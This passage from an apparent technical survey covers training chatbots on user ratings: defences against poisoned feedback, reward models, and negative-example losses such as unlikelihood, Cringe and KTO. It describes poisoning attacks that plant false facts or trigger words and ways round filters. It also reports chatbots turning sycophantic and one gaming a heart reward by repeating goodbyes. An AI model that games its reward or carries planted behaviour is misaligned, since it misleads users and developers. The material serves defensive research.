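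This rule would also discard many honest ratings, because people often ask chatbots to summarise, translate or correct pasted text. A developer could keep those ratings for judging style but not for teaching facts, though the training methods described so far don't separate the two. The rule would also be weak against insecure code, because nearly all of the program is new text and the harmful part may be a single setting.

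Chatbot Arena has used a simple filter of this kind, which discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name, since those voters know which model they are voting for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a user could get around this by asking for the name in encoded form. Paraphrasing could similarly get planted facts past a filter designed to catch them.

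### Judging the answer without the user's framing

The developer can also reduce the prompt to its plain question, have a frozen older model answer it several times, and compare those answers with the rated one. If the rated answer says that the airline has lost its licence and none of the new answers do, the statement probably came from the user's framing. The older model has to predate the suspect ratings, because a model trained on them might repeat the rumour even without that framing.

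Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this kind of comparison against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A grader model compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's stated opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed. The researchers then penalised that change when choosing answers to train on. To test the trained models, they asked each one to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the ratings shrank substantially in all three models, which had 12 to 20 billion parameters, and it also shrank for a type of text left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader was imprecise.

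Nobody in that experiment tried to plant a fact, so the method is untested against poisoning. The comparison would also penalise good answers that depend on information from the user, such as advice based on a contract the user pasted in.

The developer should use the stripped-down prompt only for judging. If the developer trained on it with the original answer and thumbs-up, the data would contain a plain question with a false answer marked as good, which is the version of the attack that reached 97%.

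### Requiring agreement from independent accounts

Another possible rule is that the model may not learn a new claim from a rating until people with no connection to each other have approved the claim. Nobody has tested this on a chatbot, but the social network X uses a similar rule for Community Notes, the corrections that its users write under misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

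The core of the system predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the overall average, i_user is how generous the rater is, and the two *f* values are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale that mostly follows political leaning. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support and i_note stays low. X normally requires i_note to exceed 0.40.

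Selvam, Baxter and colleagues showed in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that attackers can fake this kind of agreement. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested the attack on historical data. They had 100 simulated accounts rate 100 existing notes each, choosing the ratings so that the accounts would seem to hold a wide range of views and could then all support the same note. Fewer than ten supporting ratings per note were enough to push 7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could occupy the full range of positions. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, mostly for the phone numbers needed to register ten accounts. This estimate leaves out X's further safeguards.

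In response, X began recalculating scores using only the ratings it had requested from contributors. It withholds a note if this score differs too much from the original one. Attackers can still rate any note, but they can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Under the cost model, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts if X sampled 1% of users.

A chatbot developer could borrow this idea by asking randomly chosen users, or paid experts, to judge a claim before training the chatbot on it. To protect privacy, the developer would have to show them only the claim, not the original conversation. This method would work best for popular subjects. Few people could judge a claim about an obscure airline, and random users might approve a plausible falsehood in good faith.

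Agreement rules also let attackers block helpful content. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters completely suppressed the helpful notes they targeted and left other notes largely unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) estimates that such suppression takes 5% to 20% of raters. On a chatbot, a group like this could keep a true claim out of training by flagging it whenever it appeared.

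### Checking facts before rewarding them

A developer can also verify a claim instead of relying on users' opinions of it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that training with rule-based rewards is essentially immune to poisoned preferences, because a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result, and no outsider's rating is used. The paper bases this argument on how the method works and doesn't present it as a test result.

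The immunity depends on the check being a fixed rule. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attackers supplied only prompts, and a reward model did all the scoring. They looked for prompts that drew out toxic answers the reward model still scored highly. Poisoning 1% of the prompts in this way raised toxicity to as much as twice its normal level whenever a chosen trigger word appeared. Removing users' ratings therefore does not remove the risk if a learned model replaces them.

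For code, rule-based checks are practical. Hillel and colleagues measured the damage with an automatic check for the missing security step, and a developer could run the same check on rated answers before training. Such checks catch only flaws that somebody has thought to look for.

Factual claims are harder to check. A program can compare a claimed stock market fall with the day's prices, but for most claims the developer would need a search system or a person, and an attacker could also put up web pages to support the rumour. Checking every liked answer would be a lot of work, so it would make sense to start with claims to which the frozen model assigns a low probability and that several rated answers repeat.

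### Searching for clusters

An attack of this kind leaves hundreds of approved answers making the same unusual claim, a pattern that no single rating reveals. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for feedback that arrives in bursts or at fixed intervals, and for sudden shifts such as a 400% rise in top ratings from one region. It doesn't test these proposals experimentally. A patient attacker could spread the ratings over months, and a real news event would also produce a burst of similar questions with similar answers.

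Searching for repeated wording would not be enough. When Hillel and colleagues varied the phrasing of their prompts, the attack did not weaken, and in free answers it became slightly stronger. Grouping conversations by the claim in the answer, or by the model's internal representation of the prompt, should be harder to evade, but this too is untested.

General-purpose detectors have done poorly in tests against related attacks. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied attackers who contribute conversations to make the trained model leak other users' questions. The best filter they tried missed most of the poisoned conversations. Its F1 score was 0.378, about what a filter would get if it caught 38% of the poisoned conversations and 38% of what it removed was poisoned.

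In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, the best detector caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the clean ones. At those rates, a developer with 200 poisoned ratings among 100,000 would catch about 48 of them and throw away nearly 5,000 honest ratings.

Robust training is an alternative to detection, but the closest method assumes a different attacker. Yang and colleagues discount the most influential pairs. They measure influence by how much the two answers differ, so they can rank the pairs before training without knowing which labels are false. Their experiments used mostly simple models, and the attackers could only reverse labels on existing pairs. Someone who writes the prompts can also influence how much the answers differ, and might keep a false answer close to the true one so that the pair ranks low and isn't discounted.

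The general detectors failed, but they looked for records that seem odd on their own, so a search for repeated claims might still work. Nobody would have to decide which ratings are malicious. If the search found 200 liked answers saying that the airline had lost its licence, one person could check the claim in all 200 by looking up the licence once.

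## Extending a few ratings to every conversation with a reward model

Filtering makes ratings cleaner but even scarcer. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues had 94,428 organic ratings, or one for every 29 messages from the bot. They used a reward model to label the rest, in four steps:

1. Train the reward model, here a classifier of good and bad responses, on the cleaned ratings, plus labels from trusted annotators if there are any.
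2. Run the classifier on every logged response, whether or not a user rated it.
3. Discard the responses on which the classifier is unsure.
4. Train the chatbot to make the remaining good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The classifier also relabels the responses that users did rate. This corrects some careless ratings and overturns some correct ones, the pharmacist's among them.

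### The price of trusted labels

Xu and colleagues trained the same 400-million-parameter classifier on different sets of labels. It was right 82.0% of the time when trained on the denoised organic ratings, 88.8% with 22,928 crowdworker labels, and 89.2% with both. Adding four times as many organic ratings to the crowdworker labels thus raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points. A classifier seven times larger gained only 0.3 points on the same data, so the source of the labels affected accuracy far more than the size of the model.

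The researchers also varied the number of crowdworker labels:

| Crowdworker labels | Accuracy from these alone | Accuracy with about 80,000 organic ratings added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels worked better than about 80,000 organic ratings. Three crowdworkers typically judged each message, so the labels took about 5,800 judgements, which would cost around $580 at an assumed 10 cents each. Collecting the organic ratings took fifteen weeks and a public launch.

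They still helped a developer who had few trusted labels. Adding them to 1,931 crowdworker labels helped almost as much as buying another 1,931 labels, and the same was true at 3,862. With 7,724 or more crowdworker labels, they made little difference.

However, the comparison favours the crowdworkers because crowdworkers also supplied the test answers. If a user correctly flags the wrong song and the crowdworkers approve of it, a classifier that agrees with the user is marked wrong. Nearly a third of the crowdworkers' labels were also for users' messages, while the organic ratings covered only the bot's. If the test contained both kinds, the classifier trained on organic ratings had to judge users' messages without any rated examples of them in its training data.

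All of these accuracies are probably higher than they would be on ordinary messages, since the test used only messages on which three crowdworkers agreed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of filtering on a model that predicts which of two replies is more engaging. The model was right on 71% of the pairs where three annotators agreed, but on only 60% when the answer came from one annotator picked at random.

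### Discarding the uncertain cases

An accurate classifier can still produce poor negative examples, because most of the bot's messages were good. If 180 of 1,000 messages are bad and the classifier is right 82% of the time on both good and bad messages, it correctly marks 148 bad messages as bad and wrongly marks 148 good ones as bad. Half of its negative labels are wrong, about the same share as for users' flags. But the classifier finds 82% of the bad messages, while users flagged 6%.

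For most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a version they had also trained on public safety datasets. It was right on 87.5% of the test messages. By the same calculation, about 39% of its negative labels would be wrong.

A confidence cutoff can reduce this share. When Xu and colleagues trained the full-size chatbot, they found mislabelled examples after the first round. From then on, they accepted a label only if the classifier gave it a probability above 80%. A response with a 95% chance of being good would become a positive example, one with a 10% chance would become a negative example, and one with a 60% chance would be left out. This works only if the classifier is more accurate when it is more confident.

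Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found that relationship in a reward model they built from the follow-up messages in WildChat. They had a language model sort each follow-up into one of five levels of satisfaction and told it to choose the neutral level unless the evidence was strong. They then dropped nearly all the neutral cases, which left 186,000 labels on four levels. The reward model estimates the probability of exceeding each level, and its score is

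score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6 out of 4. When the model chose between two answers, it was right more often when their scores were further apart. Peng and colleagues also trained on datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The data from more users consistently gave the better model, which is another reason to cap how many ratings count from one account.

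A cutoff doesn't filter out errors that the classifier makes confidently. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when a model rightly refused a request, so they searched for such complaints and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. On test questions where refusing was right, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer on harmless questions, from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drawback the researchers pass over.

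A strict cutoff can also leave too little to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One kind of judge was a separate, frozen model that read only the request and the user's reaction, and returned "unclear" when it was not confident. An early version counted polite thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with this version stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, although the few training examples they received were still mostly correct.

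Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result. Kongsilp also tried customer-service tasks in which the customer could not see whether the agent had done the job. The judge classified the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Raising the cutoff would not have helped, because the customers themselves had mistaken these failures for successes.

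### Testing the labels on a small chatbot

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the BlenderBot data to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. When they had negative examples, they used the Cringe loss, which lowers the probability of the tokens in a bad response.

They scored each resulting chatbot in two ways. One score is the percentage of its new responses that the reward model called good. The other is F1, the overlap between the words of a response and those of an answer written by a member of the research lab. It combines the share of the bot's words that appear in the expert's answer (*P*) with the share of the expert's words that appear in the bot's (*R*):

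F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A ten-word response that shares two words with an eight-word expert answer has P = 0.2 and R = 0.25, so its F1 is 0.22, or 22 on the paper's scale. Even good chatbots score low because two people rarely phrase a reply the same way.

| Added to the training data | Reward-model score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
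| All users' messages, unlabelled | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's messages, unlabelled | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Organic likes and flags, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on organic ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good responses only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good and bad responses | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

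Every row from the second down includes the public dialogue datasets. In the second round, the retrained chatbot wrote new responses, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers added them to the training data.

Using the organic ratings directly raised the first score slightly but pushed F1 well below the baseline. When the researchers used the same ratings to train a reward model instead, both scores were above the baseline. The reward model extended roughly 80,000 ratings to millions of messages and probably averaged out some of the mistakes. Adding crowdworker labels and safety data to the reward model brought a smaller gain of 0.9 points on the first score and 0.7 on F1.

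When trained on good responses alone, the chatbot scored 90.3%, with an F1 of 16.64. Including the bad responses raised F1 by 0.84 points and the percentage by just 0.1. Training on all of the bot's old messages without labels gave almost the same F1 (16.63) as training on the good ones alone, so the reward model improved F1 only by identifying what to avoid. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs, so differences of a few tenths could be chance.

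### When the judge also wrote the labels

The first score is circular, because the reward model that grades the chatbot also labelled its training data. Suppose the reward model scores replies too highly when they end in a question. It labels those replies as good, the chatbot learns to ask more questions, and the score rises even though the conversations are no better. The rise from 83.3% to 94.5% shows mainly that the chatbot learned to produce replies the reward model scores highly. The 89.5% result is less circular because a different reward model labelled the training data, but the two reward models learned from many of the same ratings.

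F1 doesn't have this problem, but it is a crude measure and rose only from 16.52 to 17.76. Xu and colleagues report that the two scores generally rose together across their experiments, though using organic ratings directly is an exception in their table.

Meta later had the same problem in a commercial product. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before releasing version 12, they used a reward model trained on user traffic to compare it with the previous version. The reward model rated version 12 better in 70.7% of cases, the highest figure among the released versions. But in a week-long live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

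The developers had a warning, because version 12 won only 43.7% of the time on a second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's internal testers. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a sign of trouble and aim to keep the win rate below 65%. A very good score can therefore be a reason not to release a model, which makes sense if gains beyond a certain size come mostly from the reward model's errors.

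Reward models also go out of date as the chatbot and its users change. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It was right on 72.5% of new pairs from the same batch, but on only 57.2% of pairs from October. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. A developer who runs several rounds with one fixed reward model should expect its labels to get worse, so every round needs some fresh trusted labels.

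### The full-size model

Xu and colleagues then trained the 175-billion-parameter chatbot for three rounds and had people judge the results. After the first round, they noticed that the reward model wasn't detecting repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch both.

Crowdworkers judged replies to a random sample of 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on. They rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good, and that share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. The share of nonsensical replies first rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, and fell to 2.5% only in the third round. Replies that were off topic or ignored the user's last message became less common from the first round.

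Human judges make this result much less circular, but some circularity remains. The reward model had learned from crowdworkers doing the same task, so the chatbot was in effect trained to satisfy this kind of judge. Crowdworkers may well have liked the chatbot more than the public would. The sample also left out conversations with unsafe content, which the researchers handled with separate training.

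The public's ratings also improved. In 957 conversations on the open site, users liked 2.12% of the old model's messages and 3.47% of the new one's, and flagged 1.63% and 1.40% respectively. If the conversations were of the usual length and split evenly between the models, the old model received about 120 likes and 94 flags, and the new one about 200 likes and 81 flags. The increase in likes is probably real, unless a few enthusiastic users account for it, but the fall in flags could easily be chance. Users also flagged slightly more of the new model's messages as nonsensical (0.52% against 0.38%), whereas the crowdworkers had found fewer, but these numbers are even smaller.

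BlenderBot 3x therefore shows that the method can improve a chatbot, as judged by its users, but not how much of the improvement came from the organic ratings. The final reward model also used the crowdworker labels, and the researchers did not train a full-size chatbot without the organic ratings.

### Learning from hearts

Two years later, another team at Meta tested a reward model that used only users' reactions, on a far larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to send a heart, called a "Love" reaction. About one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because, among new users, hearts were the reaction most strongly associated with still using the chatbot a week later.

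They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, including good ones that nobody reacted to. The model can still learn from these labels because it only has to estimate which messages are more likely to get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

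The researchers also tested whether single ratings can replace comparisons between two answers. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on those answers, each marked good or bad. The model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two new answers than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from people who had compared both answers, so they lacked much of the noise in real thumbs-down ratings, such as annoyance at bad news.

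Han and colleagues tested whether the heart model could predict the effect of a release by using it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had measured in live tests. None of those versions was trained directly for hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a chatbot that has learned to exploit the reward model.

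The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. In the live test, each version answered about a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
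| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took hearts from 0.100% to 0.128% of messages, which is too large a change to be chance. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

Training the chatbot to earn more hearts made it less helpful. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were still typing. Han and colleagues also found the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone.

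They did little about dishonest users. The heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering out the data responsible barely helped. The team left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. The share of unsafe answers in their tests still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% at either weight given to the heart model.

Nie and colleagues relied less on users' reactions when training Meta's character chatbot. They used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, because reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples.

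### One rating and seven more attempts

A reward model needs thousands of ratings before it is any use, but an assistant that works for one person may get one rating per task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied that situation. They built DEAL, a set of 4,200 office and research tasks in which an AI agent works with files, and a simulated user returns a score between 0 and 1 and a short comment. Their training method, self-rewarded exploration, gets more out of each rating:

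1. The agent does the task once and receives its rating.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the attempt and the feedback, and writes a checklist for judging other attempts.
3. The agent tries the task seven more times on copies of the original files, without seeing the feedback.
4. The frozen copy scores each new attempt against the checklist three times, and the method takes the median.
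5. Training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each push is

advantage = (attempt's score − average of the seven scores) / (standard deviation of the seven scores)

An error in the checklist cancels only if it shifts the scores of all seven attempts by the same amount. The average excludes the user's own score because the frozen model tends to give higher scores than the user, which could make a good first attempt look poor by comparison.

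On 100 research tasks, the seven attempts averaged 29.9 points out of 100, and the best of the seven averaged 60.1. The attempts the frozen model picked as best scored 50.2 when it used a checklist based on the user's feedback and 44.1 when it used one based on the task alone.

The feedback made a smaller difference after training. Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model, scored 21.3 on new research tasks before training and 41.2 after training with the full method. It still reached 37.4 when the checklists ignored the feedback, so most of the gain did not depend on feedback. Training only on the rated attempts with a standard method gave about the same score (37.0).

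Tan and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading feedback. In a shorter run of 320 tasks, they replaced the comments on 80% of the tasks with confident bad advice. The agent scored 29.0, compared with 28.2 without feedback. The bad advice did no measurable harm overall, partly because the frozen model could still read the task and the source files. In one case, the user demanded a report in the wrong format with an invented figure of 12.5%, but the checklist still matched the original instructions.

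This is weaker protection against trolls than it sounds, because only the comments were false and the numerical scores remained correct. A troll would falsify the scores too. The checklists also failed in some cases. One task defined rank 1 as the highest average, but the misleading comment said it should be the lowest, and the frozen model copied the reversed order into its checklist. It would then have used that checklist to judge all seven further attempts.

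## Loss functions that make a bad answer less likely

Once a developer has decided which answers are bad, training has to make them less likely. For a good answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the usual loss is −log p(y | x), which falls as the answer becomes more likely. The obvious loss for a flagged answer reverses the sign:

naive loss = log p(y | x)

If the loss is the natural log of the bad answer's probability, it falls as the answer becomes less likely, but it has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from one in a million to one in a billion makes no difference that a user would notice, but it lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as cutting the probability from certainty to one in a thousand.

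### How the naive method wrecks a model

The problem is easiest to see with a single token. The model gives every possible next token a score *s*, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(token) = exp(s of that token) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the reply begins "The capital of Australia is". For the next token, the model gives "Sydney" a score of 5, "Canberra" 4 and "Melbourne" 3, and everything else scores too low to matter. The probabilities are then 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model picks "Sydney", and the user flags the reply.

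Each training step lowers the score of "Sydney" in proportion to the slope of the loss (the "push"). With the naive loss, the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability of "Sydney", so it grows from 0.335 at first to 0.99 when p has fallen to 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest on a token that the model has almost stopped using. The same weights also produce the model's other answers, so this eventually damages those too.

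Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured this damage while trying to make a model forget part of its training data. They taught the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 facts about 200 invented authors, then used the naive loss to make it forget some of those authors. When they targeted 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the goal at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. Models trained this way tend to end up repeating words or writing gibberish. Training on the remaining authors at the same time did not prevent the collapse, and the best step to stop at varied without any clear pattern.

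Their remedy compares the answer's probability with that under the reference model, p_ref:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log[1 + (p / p_ref)^β]

β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, this would be the naive loss, apart from constants. Adding the 1 keeps the loss from falling below zero and weakens the push to lower *p* as *p* drops below p_ref. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the naive method moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while theirs moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On the harder task of forgetting 10% of the authors, only their loss, combined with training on the rest, both passed the paper's test of forgetting and kept most of the model's ability.

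### Unlikelihood training

An older loss deals with the same problem one token at a time. For an unwanted token *c*, and with x_<t standing for all the text before it, the unlikelihood loss is

L_UL = −log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when the token's probability is zero. For "Sydney" the loss is −log(0.335) = 1.09 and the push is *p*, or 0.665. When the probability has fallen to 1%, the push is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the naive method.

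Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. No users were involved. They treated every token that had already appeared in the text as unwanted, unless it was the correct next token, and added the penalty to ordinary training:

loss = −log p(correct token | x_<t) − α × (sum of log(1 − p(c | x_<t)) over unwanted tokens)

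The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. In a second stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalised the tokens in repeated phrases.

When the model always picked its most likely next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The two stages together reduced the model's rate to 5.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the old model's in 82% of comparisons, so in this case lowering token probabilities did not seriously harm the model.

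A flagged reply is harder to use than a repeated phrase because the flag doesn't show which token is bad. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong, but a developer who applies the loss to the whole reply penalises all six. Since the push equals the token's probability, it is strongest on the most probable words. If the model gives "of" a 99% chance after "The capital", it gets a push of 0.99, compared with 0.665 for "Sydney". Good examples contain the same common words and raise their probability again, which is one reason to train on good and bad examples together.

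The loss also raises the scores of all the other tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities. In the example, "Canberra" gets an upward push of 0.49 and "Melbourne" gets one of 0.18.

### The Cringe loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, compare the flagged token with one plausible alternative at a time. For each token in a flagged reply, the method works as follows:

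1. Take the *k* tokens with the highest scores, leaving out the flagged one.
2. Draw one of them at random, with the likelier tokens drawn more often. Call its score s⁺, and the flagged token's score s⁻.
3. Compute the loss, which is small when the drawn token scores well above the flagged one:

L_Cringe = −log[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))] = log[1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)]

With k = 2, the method draws "Canberra" 73% of the time and "Melbourne" 27%. If it draws "Canberra", the loss is log(1 + exp(5 − 4)) = 1.31, and a push of 0.73 lowers the score of "Sydney" and raises that of "Canberra". Once "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by three points, the loss and the push are both about 0.05. If the method draws "Melbourne" at the start, the push is 0.88, and training raises the score of another wrong city.

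If the vocabulary contained only the flagged token and the drawn one, the Cringe loss would equal the unlikelihood loss. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, Cringe raises the probability only of tokens that the model already gives a fairly high probability. This assumes the model is good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. The full training loss is the ordinary loss on good examples plus α times the Cringe loss on bad ones.

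They compared their method with unlikelihood training and with Director, a method introduced in *DIRECTOR* (2022) that adds a classifier to the model's architecture to steer the choice of each token. The first two tests used a model with 400 million parameters, and the third used one with 2.7 billion. F1 again measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

| Method | Safe replies to toxic prompts | Replies without contradictions | F1 after training on rated conversations |
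|---|---|---|---|
| No training on bad examples | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| Cringe, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The repeated version adds further rounds like those of BlenderBot 3x, with a classifier labelling the model's new replies. The 99.9% result is partly circular because the same classifier graded the final model, but a separate safety tool also favoured Cringe. The last column is the closest to learning from thumbs ratings, because it uses about 22,000 conversations in which people rated each of the bot's replies as good or bad. Cringe beat unlikelihood there by only 0.3 points. Repeating the process did not raise the average, and on unfamiliar topics it lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8.

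Adolphs and colleagues assumed honest labels in these tests, but they warn that a real chatbot will probably attract trolls. With both token-level losses, a false flag pushes a correct token down harder when the model is more confident in it. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a score of 8 and "Sydney" a score of 3. If a troll flags "Canberra" and the method draws "Sydney" as the alternative, the push against "Canberra" is 0.99.

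### KTO

KTO works on whole answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge gambles. People see outcomes as gains or losses relative to some reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. KTO applies the same kind of curve to an answer's probability, which it measures against the reference model:

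r = log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

At the start of training the two models are identical and *r* is zero for every answer. It becomes positive when training makes the answer more likely and negative when training makes it less likely. The losses are

- for a liked answer, λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))]
- for a flagged answer, λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))]

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), as in DPO. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens, with 0.1 as a common choice. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count.

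In theory, the baseline z₀ is the chatbot's distance from the reference model, which is the average of *r* over the answers the chatbot would now give. A liked answer's *r* has to rise above this baseline to reduce the loss much. If training made a blunt change that raised the answer's *r* and z₀ equally, the loss would not change.

Generating fresh answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the examples already in the batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, calculate *r* for each mismatched pair, and take the average. If the average is negative, they use zero. Values of 5, −1 and 2 would give z₀ = 2, while −4, 1 and −3 would give z₀ = 0. They don't use the correctly matched pairs because people have often picked those answers as especially good or bad, so their *r* values are unusually large. The estimate is biased, as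 they acknowledge, but quick to compute. Each training step treats z₀ as a constant.

### When the push fades

KTO's push on an answer's log-probability is λ × β × σ × (1 − σ), with σ evaluated at β × (r − z₀). The next table omits the constants λ and β and shows σ × (1 − σ) for a flagged answer with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 2. The methods use different scales, so the numbers are best compared down each column.

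| r of the flagged answer | Naive | NPO, β = 0.1 | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

At *r* = −50, KTO has about 2% of its original push left, while the naive method still pushes at full strength. An *r* of −20 means that the whole answer has become nearly 500 million times less likely. Because *r* adds up over tokens, the average token has become only 18% less likely if the answer has 100 tokens, but 98% less likely if it has five. KTO therefore stops pushing on long answers after a much smaller change to each token than on short ones.

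Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much the curve matters by replacing it with a straight line, which makes the push constant, as in the naive method. They trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a public set of model-graded answers. Replacing the curve lowered Zephyr's score from 52.6% to 6.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5% to 42.0% on school mathematics problems. Removing only z₀ lowered each score by about four points.

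Fading gradients can also stall useful learning. *LaneRoPE* (2026), which trained a model to run several lines of reasoning in parallel, dropped z₀ and replaced half of KTO's curve with a line. The modified model started far from its reference model, so the ordinary curve would have given it almost no gradient early in training.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, 2025) also uses a fading push, but tapers it differently for good and bad examples. This kept training stable without a penalty for straying from a reference model.

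### Weights when likes and flags are unequal

A developer rarely has the same number of likes and flags. If n_D is the number of desirable examples and n_U the number of undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

With 1,000 likes and 10,000 flags, the developer could set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. With 9,000 likes and 1,000 flags, λ_D would be 1 and λ_U between 6 and 9. When avoiding harm matters more than giving good answers, as with toxic language, the researchers suggest giving flags more weight than this rule allows.

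The range came from experiments and is not universal. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets, and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. On balanced data, halving λ_D cut Zephyr's reasoning score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

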